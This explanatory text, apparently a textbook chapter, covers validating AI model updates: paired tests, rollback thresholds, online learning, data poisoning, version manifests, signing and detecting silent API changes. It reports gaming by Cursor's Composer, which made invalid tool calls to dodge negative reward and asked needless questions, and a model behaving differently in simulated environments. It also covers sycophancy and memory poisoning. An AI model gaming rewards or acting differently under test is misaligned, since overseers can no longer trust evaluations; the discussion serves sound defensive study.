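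Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra had also improved in one respect, as it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. The two changes may be connected, since a model that persists through difficulty may also persist when it should stop and ask. An average over all the tests could have gone up while these two evaluations went down, so a release decision needs separate limits for the behaviours that matter most.

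The accounts of this case are news reports of what OpenAI told journalists, and they include no scores. Nobody outside the company can tell how much worse Astra was, or whether a retrained copy would have had the same faults. Still, OpenAI had evaluations for these behaviours and blocked the release because of the results, whereas in 2025 it had neither a test for sycophancy nor a rule that testers' doubts were enough to stop a release.

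### A release procedure

The team should write down its limits before it sees any results, because it is tempting to excuse losses when the average is good. The support team might require a significant gain on McNemar's test, at most 2% negative flips beyond the noise floor, and no significant loss in any major category. It might also require no losses on a short list of critical questions, such as how to report a fraudulent payment.

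Paired tests come first because they need few resources. Both versions answer the same questions with the same prompts and settings, and reviewers read all the negative flips, the cases where the old version was right and the new one is wrong. If an update combines several changes, the team has to test them together, as the GPT-4o case shows. The questions should include a fresh sample from recent use.

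Some stress tests should be based on what the update changed. For example, a team that added a reward for user approval could have users propose bad ideas and check how often each version agrees. Expert testers should also be free to explore without a script. If several report that something feels wrong, the team can test that impression by collecting examples and having other people compare the two versions' answers without knowing which is which.

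**Shadow running** sends a copy of each live request to the new version but shows users only the old version's answers, so the new version's mistakes don't reach them. Suppose the versions give materially different answers to 12% of requests, and reviewers judge a random sample of 300 of these. If they prefer the old answer in 45 cases (15%), the new version is worse on about 0.15 × 12%, or 1.8%, of all requests, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3% to 2.3%. Requests on which the versions agree need a separate check, because both answers may be wrong.

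Shadow running has two limitations. In a conversation, the user's next message responds to the old version's answer, so the test doesn't show how the conversation would develop after the new version's answer. It could therefore miss sycophancy that builds up over several turns. If the model acts through tools, the shadow copy also needs simulated tools, because otherwise both versions might issue the same refund.

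**A limited release** gives the new version to a small random group of users while the rest keep the old one. Each user should stay with one version so that slow effects have time to appear. The comparison should cover the same days for both groups, because complaints may differ between a Monday and a Saturday for reasons unrelated to the model.

**The rollback threshold** is the result, chosen in advance, at which the team will withdraw the new version. Suppose 2.0% of conversations with the old version end with the customer asking for a person, and the team sets the threshold at 2.5%. The team needs about 13,800 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual 5% significance level. A service with 100,000 conversations a day would take two weeks to collect enough if it sent 1% of its traffic to the new version, and less than three days if it sent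 5%, but the larger share would expose five times as many people to the new version each day.

Checking the result every day increases the chance of a false alarm. Over two weeks, daily checks at the 5% significance level would flag a harmless update at least once in about one case in five. Statisticians correct for this by using a stricter threshold at each check. A team may reasonably accept the false alarms instead, since withdrawing a harmless update only delays an improvement. For severe harms, one confirmed case may be enough to stop the release.

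The threshold should include at least one measure that the developer did not train the model to improve. For the support model, this could be whether the customer's problem came back within a month. That result arrives too late for a quick decision, so the team should keep some users on the old version for at least that long and be prepared to reverse a release that looked successful at first.

The team should also keep the old version available and rehearse rolling back to it. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o, and limited the harm in the meantime by editing the system prompt. If a team knows how long its own rollback takes, it can set the threshold low enough to allow for the harm done during the switch.

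## Validating a model that keeps learning in use

Online learning changes a deployed model's weights as people use it, so test results soon apply to a version that is no longer in service. The more often the weights change, the sooner this happens.

### Three ways a system can change

Some systems update after every example. A spam filter, for instance, can take one training step each time a user marks a message as junk, so it judges the next message with slightly different weights. If the filter gets 100,000 corrections a day, each set of weights lasts less than a second on average, and nobody can test it before it goes into use. The team can test a copy at regular intervals and limit how far the live weights may move from the last tested copy. It can also test the updating procedure by replaying recorded corrections, with some hostile ones mixed in, and checking how the filter behaves afterwards.

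Other systems repeatedly collect data for a few hours or days, train a new checkpoint and release it. A checkpoint stays fixed while in service, so the developer can test it before release, and the result applies until the next checkpoint replaces it.

Many systems keep their weights fixed and change only their stored memory, which is not online learning in the strict sense. They save earlier conversations, notes about the user or instructions for recurring tasks, and add them to later prompts. *Enmo Safety* (2026) points out that most teams that deploy a language model cannot retrain it. It studies systems in which the surrounding software learns instead, for example by revising a safety prompt or a library of saved skills.

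Tests run with an empty memory describe the system only in that state, and few users still have an empty memory after a month. Accumulated text can matter a great deal. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open models in long conversations where the user kept pressing for something harmful. Nearly all first answers were safe, but the share of safe answers fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. That figure comes from hostile conversations and does not apply to ordinary notes, but it shows that a test of first answers can miss later failures. If a system changes only through its memory, deleting the memory restores the system that the team tested.

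### How many tests a checkpoint needs

Suppose a team wants evidence that a checkpoint gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. If the true failure rate is *p* and the team tests *n* requests chosen at random, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a clean result is the rate at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

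*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To get the bound down to 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours releases 4.8 a day, so it needs about 14,400 clean tests a day. If a reviewer takes two minutes to judge an answer, that is 480 hours of work, or 60 people working eight-hour days. An automatic grader would reduce this work, but if it misses half of the dangerous answers, the team needs twice as many tests.

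Good checkpoints will often fail this test. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 fails half as often as the standard allows, but has only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 requests without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. The team can allow for one failure by testing about 4,700 requests instead of 3,000.

Frequent releases also give bad checkpoints more chances to pass. A checkpoint with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes 5% of the time. If every checkpoint were that bad, one would pass about every four days. To keep the chance of approving any such checkpoint below 5% over a month of 144 releases, the team would need to run about 8,000 tests on each checkpoint without a failure.

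A team that pools the test results of successive checkpoints to save work can bound only their average failure rate. If ten checkpoints each pass 300 tests, the team has 3,000 passes, but one checkpoint could still have a failure rate of 1% while the other nine never fail. That checkpoint would pass all 300 of its own tests about one time in twenty.

### When earlier evidence carries over

Evidence about an old version is useful for a new one if the team can measure how far the two differ. Whenever the new version gives a bad answer, either the old version gives the same bad answer or the two answers differ. Therefore

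*p*(new) ≤ *p*(old) + share of requests on which the answers differ and the new one is bad

Suppose the old version passed 3,000 tests, so its failure rate is below 0.1%. The team sends 3,000 fresh requests to both versions and finds 150 answers that differ materially, so reviewers need to read only those 150. If none is bad, the rate at which the new version gives a bad answer that differs materially from the old one's is also below 0.1%. The new version's total failure rate is then below 0.2%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in their sum is at least 90%.

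This saves 95% of the reviewers' work but doesn't reduce the computing. The bound gets weaker, though, if the team compares each checkpoint only with the one before it. The second new version would have a bound of 0.3%, and the twentieth 2.1%. If the team instead compares every checkpoint with the same fully validated version, the reference, the bound stays at 0.2%. As the checkpoints gradually move away from the reference, reviewers will have more changed answers to read. When they have to read most of the answers anyway, it makes sense to validate a new reference in full.

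The calculation assumes that distribution shift has not made the old tests unrepresentative. Evidence about the ordinary software around the model stays valid for longer. If fixed code blocks any refund above £100, the limit holds for every checkpoint, provided the model cannot issue refunds any other way.

*Thomson* (2026), which describes further training of already capable language models, also argues that an evaluation has to establish how the final model differs from the starting checkpoint, as well as what it can do.

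### Small losses that add up

Most release rules allow a small drop in score, because a test of reasonable size cannot distinguish a drop of half a point from no drop. Suppose a rule accepts any update that scores at most 0.5 points below the previous version. After 20 updates, the model could be 10 points worse than the one the team first validated, although every update passed. At one update every five hours, that would take just over four days.

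Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the gradual loss of effectiveness that can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports simulations of the same problem in diagnostic software. In the simulations, an update could lose up to five percentage points of sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) if it improved specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), or the reverse.

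In one simulation, the manufacturer proposed models that gained 1.25 points on one measure and lost 2.5 on the other, alternating which measure gained. Each trade looked acceptable, but together they gradually lowered both measures. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for a while, then alternated between getting worse and better. The table shows the sensitivity of the model in use at the end.

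| Rule for approving an update | Steadily worsening proposals | Proposals that improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last approved version let performance fall by seven points in the first simulation. Comparing with the original version prevented that, but in the second simulation it let the manufacturer give up earlier improvements, because an update could be much worse than the current model and still beat the original. Only comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations. That rule also set stricter limits on the total number of mistaken approvals, which delayed good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, average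 sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under this rule, compared with 79.0% when the manufacturer released every update immediately.

These results are for a constant patient population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the earlier guarantees do not hold if the data change over time. Feng and colleagues' own simulations support this. When the best model differed from one period to the next, comparing with every approved version gave an average sensitivity of 68.7%, lower than the 71.2% from never updating.

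Losses can also accumulate in language models. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an older chat model, on medical, legal and programming data in turn. Its safety score, which combines refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6. After two more subjects it was 24.9. With the paper's method for protecting safety, the score fell more slowly, from 91.4 to 81.6 over the five updates. None of these updates lowered it by more than 2.7 points, so all five would have passed a rule that allowed a three-point drop per update.

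A team also has to check for forgetting. *Safe-FCL* (2026), which studies language models that several organisations train together, measures safety after each stage on all the tasks learned so far and also uses a held-out task. Repeating every old test takes more work as tasks accumulate. If each stage adds one task, 20 stages require 210 task tests.

### Using the same test again

Each time a developer uses a test set to decide whether to keep an update, the result reveals a little about the test set's contents. The developer keeps the updates that passed, including those that passed by luck, and builds on them. Eventually the model fits the test questions better than real use, even if it was never trained on those questions.

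In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tested 50 updates on the same 100 cases and learned only whether each one had passed. The starting model was already the best possible, so every update made it worse. In 75% of the simulations, at least one update passed. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

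A stricter threshold prevents this, but dividing the accepted risk equally among all possible tests makes the threshold far too strict. The developer's second update may depend on whether the first one passed, and the third on both earlier results. Three updates therefore allow for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible tests, and 15 updates allow for 32,767. If the team accepts a 10% risk of ever approving a bad update, each of the 32,767 tests gets about 0.0003%, a level at which few good updates can pass.

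Feng and colleagues found better ways to divide the risk. When an update passes, its share of the allowed risk can go to later tests. The developer can also plan in advance how it would update the model if it never saw the test results. The closer the real updates are to this plan, the less the developer can have adapted them to the test, so the threshold can be looser. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 proposed updates, most of them good, an average of two updates passed with the simple division and 5.5 with the best method.

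A service that updates every five hours goes through 15 updates in about three days, so it needs a steady supply of new test questions. Live use provides the questions, but somebody still has to judge the answers. The questions may also have to get harder. *Enmo Safety* cites SafeEvalAgent, a project which found that measured safety keeps falling as the evaluation gets harder, so a fixed benchmark overstates safety.

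### When a model shapes its own data

A model in use affects the events it later learns from. Suppose a hospital's model flags patients with a certain blood result as likely to develop a serious infection. Without treatment, 40 of every 100 such patients would develop the infection. Doctors treat the flagged patients, and only 10 in 100 develop it. In the hospital's records, the blood result is now linked to a risk of only 10%, so a model retrained on those records may stop flagging these patients. Doctors would then stop treating them, and the infection rate would return to 40%.

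The retrained model would score better on the hospital's recent records, because its prediction of 10% matches what happened, so a test on those records would not reveal the problem. The team could add treatment to the model's inputs, or test the model on patients whose doctors had not seen its predictions.

Sometimes the correct answer is impossible to observe. Feng, Emerson and Simon give the example of a blood test for early cancer whose developers check it against doctors' later diagnoses. The test result affects how patients and doctors behave. If doctors look harder for cancer after a positive result, they will find more of it in those patients, and the test will seem more accurate than it is.

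### When users supply harmful data

A system that learns from its users also learns from hostile ones. NIST, the US standards agency, defines poisoning as corrupting the data a model trains on. It gives the example of a chatbot that learns abusive language because someone inserted many instances of it into the conversation records.

The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day. Ingram (2016) reported that Tay had posted racist and sexist messages and denied the Holocaust. He quoted Microsoft's explanation: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Tay's website had included the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft later blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability in Tay.

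These statements do not explain how Tay learned, but catalogues of attacks on AI are more definite. One, reproduced on Hack Liberty, states that Tay used its conversations as training data. PromptRiskDB, which draws on a catalogue from the research organisation MITRE, adds that users corrupted Tay's dataset with a "repeat after me" command.

But according to an account in the AI Incident Database, many of the offensive messages came from users simply invoking that command. Tay could have echoed what they typed without learning anything. Some offensive replies did not involve the command, according to the same account, and it is not publicly known whether the command was built in or learned.

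Another account in the AI Incident Database claims that Tay absorbed the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. It cites Tay bringing up Hitler when asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot trained on internet text before its release could have given that reply without learning anything from users.

To settle this, an engineer would need to put the same harmless questions to a copy of Tay from its launch and another from that evening, and check whether its behaviour had changed. Removing the command would be enough if Tay had only repeated messages, but if its weights had changed, the engineer would have to restore an earlier checkpoint and remove the abusive conversations from the training data.

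Limiting each user's influence makes poisoning harder. Suppose a system learns from a million ordinary interactions in each cycle, and attackers with 1,000 accounts add 100 interactions from each. If the developer uses no more than five interactions from any account, the attackers' share of the data falls from about 9% to 0.5%. This protects against a general shift in tone, but not necessarily against a backdoor, which may need only a few examples. Attackers can also poison a system that learns from user approval by approving bad answers.

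Memory-only systems have a similar weakness. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes attackers who get a language model to save instructions in its memory, which change its behaviour in later conversations. The damage can stay with one user if each user has a separate memory, but a shared library of skills can spread it to everyone.

### Cursor's Composer

Composer is a programming model in the code editor Cursor that edits files and runs commands for its users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains it by reinforcement learning on the reactions of real users. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the method's announcement to March 2026. The cycle has five steps:

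1. Serve the current checkpoint and collect billions of tokens from its interactions with users.
2. Convert the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Calculate the change to the weights and apply it.
4. Run the new checkpoint on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, and look for significant losses.
5. Release the checkpoint if the results are good.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short so that the model learns from answers generated by the current version or a nearly identical one. Learning from an older version's answers would make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour too much.

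Cursor trains on real interactions because users are harder to simulate than computers. In an interview on Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behaves differently there. This is a good reason to train on real use, but it also makes pre-release tests that rely on simulated tasks less reliable.

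A test set can also be too small to reliably detect a real loss. Suppose it has 1,000 tasks, and the old and new checkpoints get different results on 100 of them. Even a paired comparison of the kind used for ordinary releases would miss a real loss of two percentage points about half the time. A model can therefore decline steadily even if every checkpoint's result is "no significant loss".

Cursor also ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5. Users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and its response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and do not say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. If 8% of conversations had a dissatisfied follow-up before the change, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to 7.75%. Detecting this reliably would take about 180,000 conversations with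 each version, which a popular product may have. But if the gain came from 20 checkpoints in equal steps, detecting each step would take 400 times as many conversations. An A/B test can therefore provide evidence of the total improvement without validating any individual checkpoint.

These measures are also close to the user reactions that Composer's training rewards, so they have the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update.

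#### Two learned faults

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which must follow a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Training could favour broken calls when a task is hard. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and a broken call is discarded, which effectively counts as 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a genuine attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is worse than a broken call. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

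The other fault was harder to fix because the behaviour is sometimes useful. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could not lose reward for code it had not written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. An assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise asking too often. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply.

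Both faults also create feedback loops. A broken call removed a likely failure from the training data, and a needless question prevented an edit that might have been penalised. The data then contained too few failures to correct the model.

#### Do real users expose such faults?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the job, is a greater risk in real use but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want working code and will react when they don't get it. Each attempt at cheating therefore becomes a "bug report" that Cursor can use to improve training.

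The argument is sound for faults that users notice quickly, such as when a programmer asks for an edit and gets a broken command or a needless question. But Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring, rather than complaints, caught the needless questions.

Relying on user feedback doesn't work for harms that users overlook. Suppose Composer can write a login page in two ways. Users keep the secure version 80% of the time. They would keep a shorter version 85% of the time if nobody noticed that it omits a security check. If 2% of the users who would have kept the shorter version notice the omission and reject the code, users still keep it 83.3% of the time, and training favours the insecure version. About 6% would have to notice before training favoured the secure one.

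This is made worse by timing, because Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas a security flaw may take months to come to light. Other harms fall on people who never use Cursor, such as the customers whose data the login page protects. Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work on longer tasks and get less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result. That should reveal more faults in how the program works, but a user can still accept a finished program without knowing it is insecure.

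The company needs people or tools that look for harms of this kind whether or not the user was satisfied. It could have security reviewers inspect 300 randomly chosen edits that users kept from each checkpoint. If they found no flaws, the rule of three would put the rate of flawed edits below 1%. The company should keep the results out of the reward, or training would start to adapt the model to the reviewers as well.

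### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Problems it can catch | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference version | Small losses that add up | Loss of later improvements, and faults the reference already had |
| Fresh test data | Updates that suit only the old questions | Harms that graders do not recognise |
| Limit on change per update | A sudden shift, such as one caused by a burst of hostile data | Many small shifts in one direction |
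| Monitoring | Changes in anything the team measures | Harms that nobody measures or that appear late |
| Automatic rollback | Continued exposure after an alarm | Anything that does not set off the alarm |

SafeAnchor tests several safeguards together. Guo and colleagues used 500 example conversations to find the directions in which changes to the weights most affect safety, then removed the part of each training update that pointed in those directions. After training on medicine, law and programming, this raised the final safety score from about 44 to 80, but lowered scores on tests of those subjects by about four points. Loosening the restriction on updates where it mattered less for safety raised the safety score to 82.4 and recovered 2.5 of the lost points. Making safety examples 10% of the ordinary training data instead gave a safety score of only 64.8.

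A limit of this kind protects only the behaviour that the examples cover.

After each subject, Guo and colleagues also compared the share of 200 harmful requests that the model refused with the original model's share. If it had fallen more than 5% below the original, they trained for another 200 steps with safety examples mixed in. This step, the last they added, raised the safety score by 1.5 points to 85.2. The final score was still 6.8% below the original, beyond the 5% tolerance, because the check covered only refusals while the score also covered truthfulness and bias. If the extra training fails, the method repeats it once, but has no rule for restoring an earlier version after that.

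The choice of baseline matters as much for monitoring as it does for release tests. Suppose the share of responses with edits falls by half a point with each checkpoint, and the alarm goes off at a drop of two points. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one would never trigger the alarm, but comparing with a fixed baseline would trigger it at the fourth checkpoint, after 20 hours.

Automatic rollback should restore the last fully validated reference version, because recent checkpoints may have the same fault. It should also pause training, because the next cycle will teach the model the same behaviour again if the harmful data or faulty reward is still in place. The team may also need to discard data collected while the faulty version was in service, since that version influenced what users did. If a harm takes a month to appear, the system may have produced 144 checkpoints by then,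 so the team has to keep old versions and records of which data trained each one.

A company can also train a model often without releasing every version to all users. It could serve a new checkpoint every five hours to a small group of volunteers, whose reactions provide the training data, and give everyone else a version that changes once a month after full validation. The main release would then need 3,000 tests a month instead of 14,400 a day. However, the volunteers would still be using lightly tested models, they would provide less data than the full user base, and improvements would reach most users later. Some companies may prefer the faster cycle for a coding assistant. It is much harder to justify for a model that helps to diagnose patients, and medical regulators already restrict continuous learning.

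## Recording, pinning and freezing versions

A company that wants to restore the last good version of its system, or explain an answer a customer received in March, needs an exact record of what was running at the time. The record has to include the prompt, the documents the model could search and the surrounding software, as well as the model's weights.

### What to record

A manifest lists every part of a release, with a value that identifies each part exactly. This sample is for a customer-support assistant that a company runs on its own servers. The hashes are shortened.

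| Entry | Sample value | Later question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | hash 9f2c… | Is this the checkpoint the team tested? |
| Tokenizer (splits text into tokens) | hash 41be… | Did the same text reach the model as the same tokens? |
| Code | commit 7d03… | Which program prepared the input? |
| Training data | support emails, version 14, hash c8a1… | Did the model train on this customer's complaint? |
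| Numerical precision | BF16 | Could rounding explain the change? |
| Libraries | list of exact versions, hash 5e77… | Did an update bring in new kernels? |
| Hardware | two H100 GPUs | Will a rerun add numbers in the same order? |
| Decoding | temperature 0.7, one seed per request | Can an engineer draw the same answer again? |
| System prompt | hash b310… | What standing instructions did the model have? |
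| Tools | refund tool, version 3 | What could the assistant do, and up to what amount? |
| Retrieval index (the documents it can search) | copy of 2 March | Which help pages could it quote? |
| Memory | format 2, daily copies | What had it stored about this user? |
| Safety filters | version 8, threshold 0.6 | Did a filter block or replace the answer? |

A log should record the values that differ between requests, along with the release number. Suppose a customer complains in June that the assistant promised in March to refund purchases for 60 days, although the limit is 30. The log identifies the release, and the manifest identifies the March copy of the help pages. If the page gave the limit as 60 days, the model quoted it correctly and retraining would not fix the error.

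Some systems need further entries. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists feature definitions, decision thresholds and the mapping of incoming data among the details that can alter a result. If a laboratory switches its glucose reports from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, each value is divided by 18. A model that expects the old unit will receive the wrong glucose value for every patient, even though the hash of its weights has not changed.

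### Hashes, data versions and registries

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A match is therefore excellent evidence that two files are identical. Converting a model to another file format changes the hash even if every weight stays the same, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the weights differ.

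Data versioning applies the same idea to large collections. The system stores each file under its own hash, and a version of the dataset is a list of file names and hashes. If the team adds 500 emails to a collection of a million, the new version needs only a new list and 500 new files. The hash of the list identifies the whole dataset. It doesn't prove that a model was trained on that data, because proving that would require repeating at least part of the training. If the company later has to delete a customer's emails, it can no longer rebuild the old version exactly, although it can still use the hash to detect that something is missing.

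A model registry is a database that links each release to its manifest, test results, approver and status, such as "candidate" or "in service". It records what people entered, so it is only as reliable as the controls on who can edit it. The serving program should load models by hash and not start if the hash differs from the approved one. Otherwise the registry may list version 8 while the server still runs version 7.

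### What a signature proves

An attacker who can replace a model file can often replace the hash published beside it too. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher hashes every file and signs the list of hashes with a private key, which is a secret number. The user then hashes the downloaded files and checks the signature with the matching public key. *Sentry* (2025) adopts Sigstore, a signing framework that works this way.

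The OpenSSF Model Signing format is used to sign a directory of model files. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but a signature gives no protection unless someone checks it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to arrange that check themselves when a server downloads a model.

A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since the holder of the key signed them. It is not evidence that the model is safe, because a publisher can sign a model that contains a backdoor. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) states that current checks cover the model but not the libraries and drivers it runs on, and that they lack an efficient way to link a model to its training data.

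People also often run a different file from the one the developer signed. Many download a quantized copy, with weights rounded to about four bits each so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the original developer usually makes this copy, so the developer's signature does not cover it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature only identifies them. To show that the copy is faithful, an outsider has to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

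Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether this is possible for 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies. The inputs to the conversion were available for 148 of them. Nineteen named the release of the conversion program, but none recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, so none met the standard for an exact rebuild.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. With the published information alone, they could not reproduce any of the standard four-bit files. They reproduced seven of eight files after working out how many bits each part of the model received and whether the compiler merged a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which changes the rounding. One compiler setting made the output identical on all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of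 quality, but it isn't the default.

An exact rebuild detects a dishonest conversion, but not an attack in which someone prepared the original weights so that an honest conversion produces a harmful model. In that case, the rebuilt file will match the converted one.

### Fixed names at commercial providers

A customer of a hosted model never sees the weights and has to identify them by name. Some names refer to one fixed version, or snapshot, while others are aliases that the provider can point to a newer version. A customer who uses an alias may get a new model without changing anything.

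A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a fixed snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in model names with the 4.6 generation. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommended fixed versions for production. A customer can look up the snapshot behind an alias with the request described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*, and record the snapshot's name in the manifest.

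Pinning a model version fixes only part of the service. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. If a previously stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic says such an update is the most likely cause.

#### Retirement

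Providers also retire fixed versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before publicly released models are retired. On 30 September 2026, the company announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 14 months after the date in its name. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says the company has deprecated most models about a year after release.

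OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5, which shuts down on 11 December 2026. But it announced the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead, so customers can't count on six.

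A hospital that needs four months to validate a replacement model cannot wait for a 60-day retirement notice, so it has to start testing successors before its current version has a retirement date. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but customers cannot send requests to them, so an investigator can no longer rerun an old incident. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after it shuts down a model. An organisation that must be able to rerun a model for ten years is safer holding the weights itself.

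Other parts of the manifest can expire too. OpenAI has scheduled its stored prompts and evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers should keep prompts and tests in their own files. A fine-tuned model shuts down with its base model, and from 6 January 2027 OpenAI's self-serve customers will be unable to fine-tune a replacement on its platform. On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default, so a test that ran at temperature 0 on an older model has no exact equivalent on these models.

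### Testing for a silent change

Customers can test for changes that a provider does not announce. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed an inexpensive method for services that return token probabilities:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x", request a single token and record the log probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens. Repeat this, for example, ten times.
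2. Do the same later.
3. For each of the *n* tokens, average the log probability before and after, and compute *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |average before − average after|.
4. Mix all the responses, split them at random into two equal groups and compute *S* again. Repeat this many times.

If random splits almost never give an *S* as large as the real one, the service has probably changed. The random splits show how much *S* varies because of ordinary rounding noise, so the customer doesn't need a deterministic server. Fu and colleagues found similar amounts of noise in all four models they tested, but they used one GPU at a time, and a service spread over many machines may be noisier.

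A single token is informative because most changes to a model slightly alter nearly all its probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models and could often detect one step of fine-tuning. Their method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test with 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compared longer answers. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year with their method, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the test of longer answers. Fine-tuning through a small adapter was harder to detect because it changes the weights much less.

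They then monitored 189 endpoints (a model as served by a particular provider) for over four months. An hourly test at the usual 5% level would raise more than one false alarm a day on each endpoint, so they counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, though such a strict threshold could miss small changes. No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. Two declined to give details, and one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

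The test cannot distinguish a new checkpoint from a library update. It also requires token probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A provider could recognise the prompt "x" and treat it specially. A new safety filter for medical questions would probably not change the answer to "x", so the test would miss it.

Customers should therefore also save a set of their own questions and resend them regularly. Suppose 6% of the answers to 200 questions normally differ in meaning between two runs. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, so a week with 24 changed answers (12%) is very unlikely to be chance. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other changes, including edits to the system prompt and replacement by a smaller model, and a test with real questions is more likely to reveal how these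 affect the customer.

### How frozen models age

Freezing the weights prevents retraining from changing a system's behaviour, but other things can still change it. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues report that two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Even if the prompt stays the same, behaviour can change as tools return new data, memories grow and people learn to ask for different things.

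A frozen model can also become less accurate as the world changes. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a formula that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to rank over five million patients by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The formula was fitted to 2016 data, and the researchers applied it unchanged to each year's patients up to 2020, treating the top tenth as high-risk. The share of this group who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and false alarms rose by an estimated 18,288. Nearly all of the decline came with the pandemic, and the researchers found no significant change from 2016 to 2018.

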